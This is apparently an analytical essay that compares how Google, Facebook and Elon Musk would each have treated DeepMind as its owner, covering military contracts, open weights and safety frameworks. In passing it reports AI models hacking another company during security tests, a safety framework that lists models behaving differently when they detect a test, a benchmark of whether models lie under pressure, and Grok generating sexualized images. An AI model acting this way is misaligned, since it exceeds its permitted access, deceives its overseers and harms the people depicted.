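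In April 2026 Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but The Next Web describes that language as advisory. Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it would not know if the Pentagon ignored these limits. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own.

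Google defended its deal with the Pentagon by telling the Washington Examiner that it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Most of its competitors signed similar deals, so a different owner of DeepMind might have done the same. But Anthropic, a rival laboratory, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by naming it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Google could also have refused, but it did not want to face such consequences.

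Google gets 2 instead of 0 because it still turns some work down. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google apparently won't build a weapon system itself but will supply a general model to others who might build one.

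**Effect on the pace of the race.** DeepMind's sale to Google had already done some damage by 2018 because it helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. ChatGPT then led Google to declare a "code red", and *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that Google intended the merger of its two AI labs to "significantly accelerate" its progress. In late 2025 Gemini 3 did so well that OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By the summer of 2026 one DeepMind engineer was telling Nolan about constant 60-hour weeks, and Kavukcuoglu called for "absolute intention and velocity" in a message on taking over, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

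Google's money should have made it less hurried than laboratories that must keep raising funds. Hassabis has said that DeepMind feels no immediate pressure to make knee-jerk decisions about revenue, and he has proposed a US government body to set standards for all the leading laboratories. Both count only slightly in Google's favour, because it has raced anyway. Google earns most of its money from search, so it has a strong reason to hurry when a chatbot might replace search.

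### Whether a seat at the table was enough

Hassabis has come to think that being trusted and involved in decisions does more for safety than formal structures. He has a decent case, because a board that meets a few times a year knows only what managers tell it, while somebody who runs the laboratory can decide what it builds, whom it hires and which tests a model has to pass. Google's finance chief says that the company's leaders already feared AI running amok. If so, Hassabis did not have to persuade them that the risk was real, and they might listen more to a colleague they trusted than to a committee they resented.

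The critics reply that the influence failed when it was needed. Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon deal. Months earlier, he had sent Hassabis a proposal on military use. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) says that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had not acted on it by the time Google signed, and that senior managers had insisted all along that Google wouldn't sign. Posting as TurnTrout, Turner added that Hassabis says the company's principles haven't changed, yet co-wrote the post that removed the weapons pledge. The blog post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls the episode "a cautionary tale", since Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this would not happen.

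Turner is a participant with a grievance, and Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private. Hassabis may also have changed his mind about military work, in which case he had the influence and chose not to use it. That would be a problem for the theory too, because a safeguard that depends on one man's judgement lasts only as long as he keeps the same views and the same job. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays a report that Hassabis was not forced out and had handed daily operations to Kavukcuoglu about a year before the announcement. If that is right, he was no longer running the laboratory day to day when Google signed with the Pentagon.

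The critics have the stronger argument about Google. Their case about formal structures in general is less clear, because DeepMind never had one that worked. The ethics board met once, and the nine-seat board never existed, so neither Hassabis nor the critics can know whether a strong board would have failed. The record supports the narrower conclusion that an owner with full legal control will avoid creating such a board if it can.

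Google probably meant what it promised in 2014. DeepMind had nothing to sell yet, so a ban on military customers lost Google no sales that year, and the concession on control over AGI concerned something that might never exist. Keeping the promises meant giving up more as AI moved to the centre of Google's business, and Google abandoned them at roughly the same time. The timing is imperfect evidence, since American politics and the whole industry's attitude to defence work also changed in 2025 and 2026. But Pichai objected to the nine-seat board, and the talks ended, years before either change.

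Promises made when a company is sold tend to weaken once its technology becomes central to the owner's business. A comparison of possible owners should therefore give much less weight to what each would have signed in 2014 than to what it would have wanted from DeepMind ten years later and whether anyone could have stopped it. Facebook's refusal of an ethics board also matters less than it first appears, because the board that Google accepted met only once.

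## Judging Facebook as the owner

Facebook would probably have been a somewhat less safe owner of DeepMind than Google was. The founders would have had less protection against the chief executive, and Facebook put less effort into research on keeping AI under human control. The two companies ended up with similar positions on military use. This comparison is quite uncertain, because Facebook built its record in AI after failing to buy DeepMind, and owning the laboratory would have changed some of that record.

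### Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus

Between 2012 and 2014 Facebook agreed to buy three companies and said each would keep running itself. These deals are the closest comparison for what Hassabis would have experienced, since the same chief executive made similar promises in the same years.

| | Instagram | WhatsApp | Oculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | April 2012, $1 billion | February 2014, $19 billion | March 2014, $2 billion |
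| Promise | Facebook would grow it independently | Autonomy, and no advertising | Independence, and no need for a Facebook account |
| What changed | Disputes over staff and money | Shared users' phone numbers with Facebook from 2016 | New users needed a Facebook account from 2020 |
| Founders' exits | 2018 | 2017 and 2018 | 2017 and 2018 |

Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom testified in April 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission was trying to break up Facebook's parent company, that Zuckerberg came to see Instagram's growth as a threat to Facebook and starved it of resources (Nolan, 2025, *Instagram cofounder Kevin Systrom skewers Mark Zuckerberg*). SiliconANGLE's *Instagram co-founder supports FTC’s case in landmark Meta monopoly trial* (2025) adds that tensions built between the two men until Systrom resigned. Zuckerberg had told the court a week earlier that Facebook invested heavily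 in Instagram, Storyboard18 notes. Instagram passed a billion users a few months before Systrom left, so the shortage can't have been very severe. But Zuckerberg had the final say over resources, and Systrom could only accept his decisions or leave.

The WhatsApp case is worse, because the promise was more specific. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and told users in 2014 that nothing would change. Two years later WhatsApp began passing phone numbers to Facebook to help target advertisements. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for telling regulators that it could not reliably match accounts across the two services, when its staff knew that it could. Acton left in September 2017, before all his shares had vested, and by his own account gave up about $850 million. Google also absorbed Streams after a public promise of separation, but no regulator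 found that Google had misled it about that.

Some of what WhatsApp's founders wanted lasted. The app finished adding end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages, in 2016 and still has it. It had no advertising until 2025. Encryption probably survived because engineers had built it into the product and removing it would have caused a public row. DeepMind's founders had no similar safeguard to build in, because nobody knows how to write a ban on military customers into a learning algorithm.

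These three cases are only a loose guide to how Facebook would have treated DeepMind. The sample is small, and all three companies sold products whose users mattered to Facebook's business, while DeepMind had no users. Facebook's own research laboratory, where LeCun stayed for twelve years and published most of what his researchers found, is a better guide to DeepMind's first years under Facebook. The acquisitions are more informative about what Facebook does once a technology matters commercially, as AI later did.

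Facebook's bonuses would probably have kept DeepMind's founders for four or five years. Together with the exits in the table, this suggests that Hassabis would have left between 2017 and 2020. At Google, he ran the laboratory for twelve years. If he had left Facebook in 2018, he could have raised money for a new laboratory and taken many of his researchers with him. It would then have mattered less which company had bought DeepMind.

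A founder who falls out with Zuckerberg has nobody in the company to appeal to. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of all shares, but his carry ten votes each while ordinary shares carry one, so he has about 60% of the votes, enough to replace any director. Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, together held a majority of votes too, so the two companies differed less in this respect than Zuckerberg's critics tend to assume. But from 2015 Google had a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, below its founders, and for a few years DeepMind could appeal his decisions to Page.

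### Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI

Zuckerberg has played down the danger of AI for as long as he has talked about it, though his reasons have changed. On 19 November 2014, ten months after Google bought DeepMind, he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, along with two of his AI researchers and two other executives. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that the Facebook group tried and failed to convince Musk that he was wrong to fear AI. The quarrel became public in July 2017, when Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible" because panic could delay benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

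Hassabis told Metz that he found both men's views extreme, and that researchers should use the quiet years to prepare for more serious ones. At Facebook he would have had to persuade someone who thought the worry itself did harm to fund that preparation. That would have been difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since in April 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that many AI systems make decisions in ways people do not understand, and called this a central question for the next decade.

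Zuckerberg's latest statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay from August 2026 (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021). He now accepts that humanity could lose control of AI. However, in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. He argues, roughly, that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligent system could be good to everyone. Safety must therefore come from many systems that serve different people and keep each other in check, as competitors do in an economy. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

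Zuckerberg illustrates this with lawyers. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than today. The example works because a court gives each side time to answer the other, but a new pathogen could spread before anybody's AI had designed a vaccine. Meta admits in its essay that there are few precedents for judging biological risk and proposes to change course if harmful examples begin to emerge, which is reasonable if the first one does little harm.

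The essay also claims that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal AI agents, the companies will by then have solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. But wide use shows only that people trust the agents. A system could behave well while people can still correct it and badly afterwards. Meta's own safety rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, list AI behaving differently when it detects a test as one way people could lose control of it.

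Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's theory, as he acknowledges. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computers. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would produce slightly more intelligence than everyone else could with the other 99%. He proposes building so much capacity that most of it can serve individuals while a smaller part goes to self-improvement. But by his own figures, having most of the capacity would not let individuals keep up with such a system unless its improvements spread to everyone else's machines very quickly.

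Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI, whereas Zuckerberg thinks delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign laboratories the lead.

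The fear of concentrated power is serious, and DeepMind's founders shared it. To guard against it, they wanted a board that could withhold AGI from DeepMind's owner, but Zuckerberg now regards withholding it as the greatest danger. If he had owned DeepMind and held the same views, he would have disagreed with the founders about the main purpose of their safeguard while holding voting control of Facebook.

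### Facebook's own AI work

Without DeepMind, Facebook built an open academic laboratory, FAIR, which did little that alarmed anyone for a decade. LeCun, who led it, did not expect machines to become dangerous, or even especially capable, soon. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional at the board game Go, he said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. A laboratory led by a sceptic is in less of a hurry, which helps slow the race to build AGI, but it also has less reason to study how to control AGI. Metz noted in 2018 that DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on AI safety, but named none at Facebook.

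Meta's first big decision about releases concerned LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Some people feared that criminals and foreign adversaries would exploit it. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reports that Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, who wanted to release it, at a time when companies were competing for talent and attention. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. The leak did not change Zuckerberg's preference for openness over safety concerns, and in July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use commercially.

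Llama's terms of use originally banned military applications. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, a few days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model. Meta made this change three months before Google dropped its own weapons pledge. In 2025 Meta also agreed to develop headsets for the US military with Anduril, a weapons company that Palmer Luckey founded after losing his job at Oculus.

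Meta published its first rules for dangerous models, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, nine months after Google published its first rules. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that made a catastrophe possible if it could not reduce the risk (Meta, 2025). The rules covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, seven months after Google had extended its rules in a similar direction.

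In the new version, Meta also changed the instruction for the highest level of risk from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still says that it will continue only once tested safeguards have reduced the risk, so the retreat is smaller than the new wording suggests. The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because it applies to a model that would "substantially contribute" to a disaster during development, while the old one required that the model "uniquely enable" it. A more serious weakness is that the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, runs the laboratory that builds the models, helps to decide how risky they are, and can approve their deployment.

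Llama 4 had disappointed, so in the 2025 reorganisation Zuckerberg paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Wang's data-labelling company, and put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg also hired researchers from rivals, with pay offers that reportedly reached $100 million or more. LeCun, who now reported to Wang, left at the end of the year to start his own company. The research laboratory lost its independence soon after AI went from marginal to central in Facebook's business, much as DeepMind did at Google.

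Zuckerberg also became more cautious about openness. He wrote in a July 2025 letter, quoted by Fortune (2025), that Meta would need to be "rigorous" about risks and "careful about what we choose to open-source". The next model, Muse Spark, was proprietary when it came out in April 2026, and *Life After Llama* describes the change as a loss for developers who had built on Llama. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, explain that Meta had started to favour models it could charge for. This makes it hard to say how much of the change was due to caution.

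By October 2026 Meta had settled on publishing the weights of some models and not others. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and then of Muse Spark Open, a version of its previous flagship. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, the company would not say whether it would publish the weights. It also did not say whether it would publish the weights of its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that these two went on sale with a short account of their safety and a promise of a fuller one.

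Meta does test its models, and it said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that Muse Spark was not autonomous enough to pose a loss-of-control risk. In August it admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces this to an outside contractor's mistake, which gave the model internet access. Anthropic had already disclosed a similar problem, and Google later confirmed break-ins by Gemini, so the incident barely distinguishes Meta from its competitors.

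### Whether open weights make AI safer

Llama is the main evidence both for the view that Facebook would have been a reckless owner and for the view that it would have been a better one than Google. Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can examine a model and find faults that its maker missed or hid. They also say that defenders need good tools. Meta points out in its essay that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on open models to patch its systems after a security incident in 2026. Supporters further argue that if anyone can run a capable model, no company can cut people off from AI or decide alone what it may be used for. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that he agreed with Zuckerberg on this, but that only Meta would gain if everybody used Meta's models.

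Opponents reply that a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, even if it later finds a dangerous flaw. Users can also train the safeguards out of an open model, often cheaply. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without the company's other protections. The licence requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, but Lambert expects many to ignore its terms and Meta to pursue only the worst cases. Open weights would also have made the founders' ban on military use nearly impossible to enforce.

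The harm a release does depends partly on what else people can download. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open models were better than the best Western ones before Meta released Muse Spark Open, so someone planning an attack in October 2026 gained little from the release. This defence of Meta is weaker for 2023, when Llama was among the best open models and helped create the market that Chinese laboratories later took over.

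The two sides disagree mostly because they have different models in mind. For the models Meta has opened so far, the benefits to researchers and defenders may well have been as large as the harm. For AGI, the argument for openness holds only if defenders keep up with attackers in every field, including biology, and a mistake would be permanent. Zuckerberg seems to accept some of this in practice, since he keeps the best model closed and opens a weaker one, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma.

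### How owning DeepMind would have changed Facebook

If Facebook had bought DeepMind, it might not have shared the lab's work as openly as it shared Llama. In the interview clip published by Fortune, Zuckerberg says that because Facebook did not end up with "this closed lab", it got "all these academic folks", who laid the foundation for its open-source approach. On this account, buying DeepMind would have given Facebook a secretive laboratory in London, and there might have been no Llama.

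Zuckerberg's story is plausible but probably too simple. Facebook began giving away the designs of its data centres in 2011, two years before it hired LeCun. It also had a commercial reason for openness, because it earned its money from advertising and so lost little revenue by giving away models, which hurt rivals that sold theirs. Facebook announced LeCun's appointment weeks before Google bought DeepMind, so it might have ended up with both his laboratory and DeepMind. The two would have competed for researchers and computers, as DeepMind and Google Brain did.

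Openness is therefore the weakest evidence in Meta's record of how it would have treated DeepMind. The thin record on safety research is also weak evidence, because Legg and Hassabis cared about the subject and LeCun did not. The researchers Zuckerberg had hired, two of whom were at the dinner with Musk, may have influenced even his opinions in 2014. Meta's spending in 2025 was a response to falling behind, which might not have happened if Facebook had owned DeepMind. But neither Zuckerberg's voting control nor his habit of drawing acquired companies into the main business depends on who ran his laboratory.

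In the best case for Facebook, Hassabis becomes Zuckerberg's main adviser on AI and persuades him to take the risks seriously. Facebook needs AI to rank posts and target advertisements, but not AGI, so it leaves the laboratory alone for seven or eight years. Legg builds a safety group, and the founders keep their best models private. When ChatGPT appears in 2022, it threatens Google's search business much more directly than it threatens Facebook's social network, so Facebook can wait.

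In the worst case, the founders would have left by 2018 and Zuckerberg would have replaced them with someone more obliging. Apple's privacy changes of 2021 made it harder to track iPhone users, which Meta said would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the next year. Meta would have responded by moving DeepMind's researchers to advertising. In 2022 its share price fell by almost two-thirds, and it laid off 11,000 people while still spending billions on virtual reality. When the AI race began, Zuckerberg would have published the weights of whatever the remaining researchers had built.

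The money troubles in the second story really happened, and they were followed by cuts to research like DeepMind's. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Meta had disbanded a small team that predicted the shapes of proteins as it turned towards commercial AI. DeepMind's work on the same problem won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind would have been harder to cut because it would have cost Facebook hundreds of millions of dollars, but research with no product attached was clearly less secure at Facebook than at Google.

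The worst case seems somewhat closer to what would have happened, mainly because the best case requires the founders to stay, and no comparable founder stayed at Facebook as long as Hassabis did at Google. The scores below use the same scale as Google's, but they are guesses because Facebook never owned DeepMind.

| Yardstick | Google, late 2026 | Facebook, worst case | Facebook, best case | Facebook, most likely |
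|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over use | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety research | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Release policy | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Military and surveillance use | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Effect on the pace of the race | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Facebook scores low on control because of Zuckerberg's voting power. In Facebook's favour, he wrote in August 2026 that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker" on superintelligence, and he gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Google has nothing quite like this. But Zuckerberg can replace the directors, so the arrangement would constrain everyone at Meta except him.

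The gap in safety research is the most important one and the easiest to misjudge. Facebook's actual record is too pessimistic a guide, because DeepMind would have brought its own safety researchers, whom FAIR lacked. Facebook scores lower mostly because safety research might have been cut in 2022 and the people who would have defended it would probably have left. Facebook also loses a point on release policy because Zuckerberg was willing to release his best model openly in 2023, and Google was never willing to do that with its own.

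The two companies barely differ on military use, since both loosened their limits on it within months of each other. Surveillance could have been a problem earlier at Facebook, which ran facial recognition on its users' photos until 2021 and paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over it.

As DeepMind's owner, Facebook might have felt less threatened by ChatGPT than Google did, which could have slowed the race a little. But Google would still have had Google Brain, whose researchers in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Two rich companies would have had first-rate laboratories from 2014, whereas in fact Google had both. Musk, who left Zuckerberg's dinner unpersuaded, would also have had about as much reason to start OpenAI to counter Facebook as he had to counter Google.

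## Judging Elon Musk as the owner

Musk would probably have been a less safe owner of DeepMind than Google was, even though he feared AI more than any other bidder did. His bid was the weakest, and he probably could not have found the money in time. The best evidence of how he would have treated DeepMind comes from OpenAI, where he demanded control in 2017, and from xAI, the AI company he started in 2023.

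### The call from a closet

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, gives the fullest account of the bid. The piece comes from his biography of Musk, who let Isaacson shadow him for the book. Isaacson puts Musk's investment in DeepMind at $5 million. A few weeks after first talking to Hassabis about the dangers of AI, Musk described the company to Page, a close friend he often stayed with. *Book review* describes this as bragging that may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind, a purchase Musk later tried to stop.

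At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Page planned to buy DeepMind. He and Nosek tried to raise the money to prevent it. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI.

Isaacson places this at the end of 2013, while Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, says Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014. The dates are compatible because news of Google's deal broke on 26 January and the bid can have lasted only a few weeks. It is less clear how far the bid got. Mallaby writes that DeepMind rejected it, but according to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023), it never reached the company's board. Both accounts are right if Hassabis turned Musk down before there was an offer for the board to consider.

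Isaacson gives no price or terms. *Book review* notes that sources conflict on whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more autonomy, as one would expect if Musk never put anything in writing. Metz and colleagues do not mention a bid, only Musk's anger at losing the company.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, seems to have revealed little new about the bid. His reported testimony was about Page. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, from Aaj News, reports that Musk recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist". Isaacson dates that quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, date it to the party in July 2015. If they are right, the insult came eighteen months too late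 to explain the bid. The two men had argued about AI many times, though, so Musk may well have distrusted Page by 2013 anyway.

### Whether he could have paid

Musk was rich in 2013, but he had little cash. Forbes estimated his fortune at $6.7 billion that September, nearly all of it in shares of Tesla and SpaceX. To match Google's $650 million, he would have had to sell or borrow against about a tenth of his fortune. Tesla lost $74 million that year. According to Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk was worried enough about Tesla's survival that spring to discuss selling it to Page.

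The most realistic way to pay for DeepMind would have been with Tesla shares. Tesla was worth about $18 billion at the end of 2013, so issuing $650 million of new stock would have diluted existing shareholders by only about 3.5%. Investors lent the company $2 billion a few weeks after the DeepMind sale, but that money was for batteries. Musk would have had to convince Tesla's board over Christmas that a carmaker needed a laboratory with no product, and then convince DeepMind's investors to take volatile shares when Google was offering cash.

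Nosek's firm, Founders Fund, could not have filled the gap. Its entire 2011 fund was $625 million, less than Google paid just to buy DeepMind. Thiel had also lost interest in the idea by late 2012 because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. *Book review* doubts that Musk could have raised enough without Thiel.

Paying to run the laboratory would have been harder still. In a 2018 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computers. Musk's record as a funder suggests he would have struggled to pay this much. When he and others were planning OpenAI in 2015, he urged them to announce $1 billion in commitments and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI later said he had given less than $45 million,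 about two months of DeepMind's operating expenses at the 2016 rate.

Musk would have been short of money until around 2020, when Tesla's share price began to make him the richest person in the world. Until then, DeepMind would have needed outside investors or would have had to justify its funding through work for one of Musk's companies. Hassabis wanted computing power above all, and Musk had none to offer. Musk had perhaps a one in ten chance of closing a deal.

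### The fight for control of OpenAI

Musk first had a real share in running a leading AI laboratory at OpenAI, the nonprofit he co-founded in December 2015. He was initially happy to share control. In June 2015, Sam Altman had proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including Musk, decide difficult questions about its use. Musk replied, "Agree on all." But OpenAI had no technology yet, so Musk gave up little by agreeing, as Google had when it accepted an ethics board in 2014.

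By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a company that could take investment. Musk wanted to control it. He testified in 2026 that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, Newsday (2026) reports. Altman told the court that Musk had first asked for 90% of the shares, according to DW. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in a message at the time that Musk was insisting on between 50% and 60%.

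Musk said his control would be temporary, and in an email of 13 September 2017 he described how it would end. He would start with the right to fill four of seven board seats, or 57%. As investors and independent directors joined, the board would grow to 12 and perhaps 16 seats, and his share would fall to 25%, the lowest he was comfortable with. He wrote that if everyone else on such a board was against him, "we should probably lose."

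A serious flaw in the plan was that the board could have grown only as fast as Musk allowed. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment, and Musk would have appointed four. He may not have intended this, since he wrote the email after midnight and said he was "super tired". But Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

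A week later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Sutskever thought Musk might sincerely plan to give up power and then change his mind once AGI was close. He pointed out that OpenAI existed partly because Musk feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

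Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough. He told them to start their own company or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop paying until they committed to staying. To his credit, he then dropped his demand for control instead of forcing it through. But he also showed that he could use money to end an argument, and DeepMind would have depended on him for much more money.

According to Fortune (2026), Altman recalled in court that his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk suggested that perhaps it should pass to his children. This is a rival's recollection of a casual remark, so it would be unfair to treat it as a plan, but it suggests that Musk had not thought much about limiting his own power.

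The dispute resumed in January 2018, when Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". He proposed that OpenAI's researchers help Tesla build self-driving cars, and that the sales pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and said OpenAI had no hope of competing with Google except through Tesla. Months earlier, Sutskever had objected even to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to make money for its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission. The others refused, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

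OpenAI tells much the same story on its website, but that alone is weak evidence because OpenAI was defending itself against Musk. The emails are better evidence because nobody wrote them for a jury. The trial did not settle who was right. PBS reports that the judge dismissed the case after the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal.

DeepMind under Musk would probably have faced the same proposal sooner. He could not afford to fund it for long, and Tesla announced its first driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in October 2014. Hassabis would have had to assign some of his researchers to work on cars. That work would not have been dangerous and might even have slowed progress towards AGI. But it would have tied the laboratory to a business that could not easily let an ethics board withhold its best technology.

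### xAI and Grok

Musk told Isaacson in 2023 that he was starting xAI because he needed "to focus on making AI safe". He thought an AI built to seek the truth would want to understand the universe, and would preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of it. This is a weak basis for safety, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists often harm the mice they study.

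In March 2023, Musk set up xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He registered xAI as a benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC later reported that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. By then Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public mission.

xAI was slow to write safety rules. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline of May for a final version, and produced one in August. In between it released Grok 4, then one of the strongest models in the world, without a safety report. The final rules set a limit for dishonesty on a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI could release a model as long as it lied less than half the time. On the witness stand Musk did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according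 to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. OpenAI's lawyer also confronted him with having called its safety team "jackasses".

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has had three notable failures. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an employee's unauthorized change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, and xAI blamed instructions that told it not to be afraid of offending people. Around New Year 2026, users found that it would edit photographs to undress the people in them. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an estimate from Virginia's lawsuit that Grok made three million sexualized images in ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

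O'Shei argues that this was a choice, because engineers know how to block such images and xAI advertised Grok as more rebellious than its rivals. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over the images in November 2026. New Mexico sued on 1 December, naming Musk personally and alleging that the companies ignored staff warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). A former engineer says xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety and wider AI risks (Mullick, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

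The three failures are relevant because they show what happened at a laboratory Musk ran when a safeguard made the product less entertaining. None of them involved an AI escaping human control, which is what Musk and DeepMind's founders feared most. There have been some improvements since, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a September release that the company presented as safer.

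SpaceX was the defendant because it had absorbed xAI in February 2026. The laboratory now trades as SpaceXSI and is legally SpaceXAI LLC, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). *Book review* calls it strange that someone who feared AI in the hands of a big corporation would put his own AI into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. SpaceX is also a military contractor, and was already trying to win launch contracts from the US Air Force when Google bought DeepMind. If Musk had put DeepMind into SpaceX, the founders' ban on military use would have been under threat within months.

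Musk has become less cautious about weapons since then. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, which Google left after an ethics review.

Many of xAI's leaders have also left, including half of its twelve founders by that February. Igor Babuschkin, a founder and former DeepMind researcher whom Musk had recruited personally, left in 2025 to start a fund that supports AI safety work, among other things. Hassabis might have lasted longer, since Musk admired his ability in 2013, but few people who share power with Musk keep it for twelve years.

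### What his fear of AI was worth

The argument for Musk is that he took the risk of extinction from AI seriously when almost no other business leader did. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research, a large sum for a field with very little money. That May he met President Obama to ask for regulation. He kept some of these views even after he had his own AI company to protect, and in 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. Even Altman said in 2023, after Musk had begun attacking him, that he thought Musk "does really care".

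It is easy to imagine a good outcome in which Musk paid Legg to build a large safety group, asked governments to regulate AI and kept dangerous work secret. He was less committed to openness than his later speeches suggest. He replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI.

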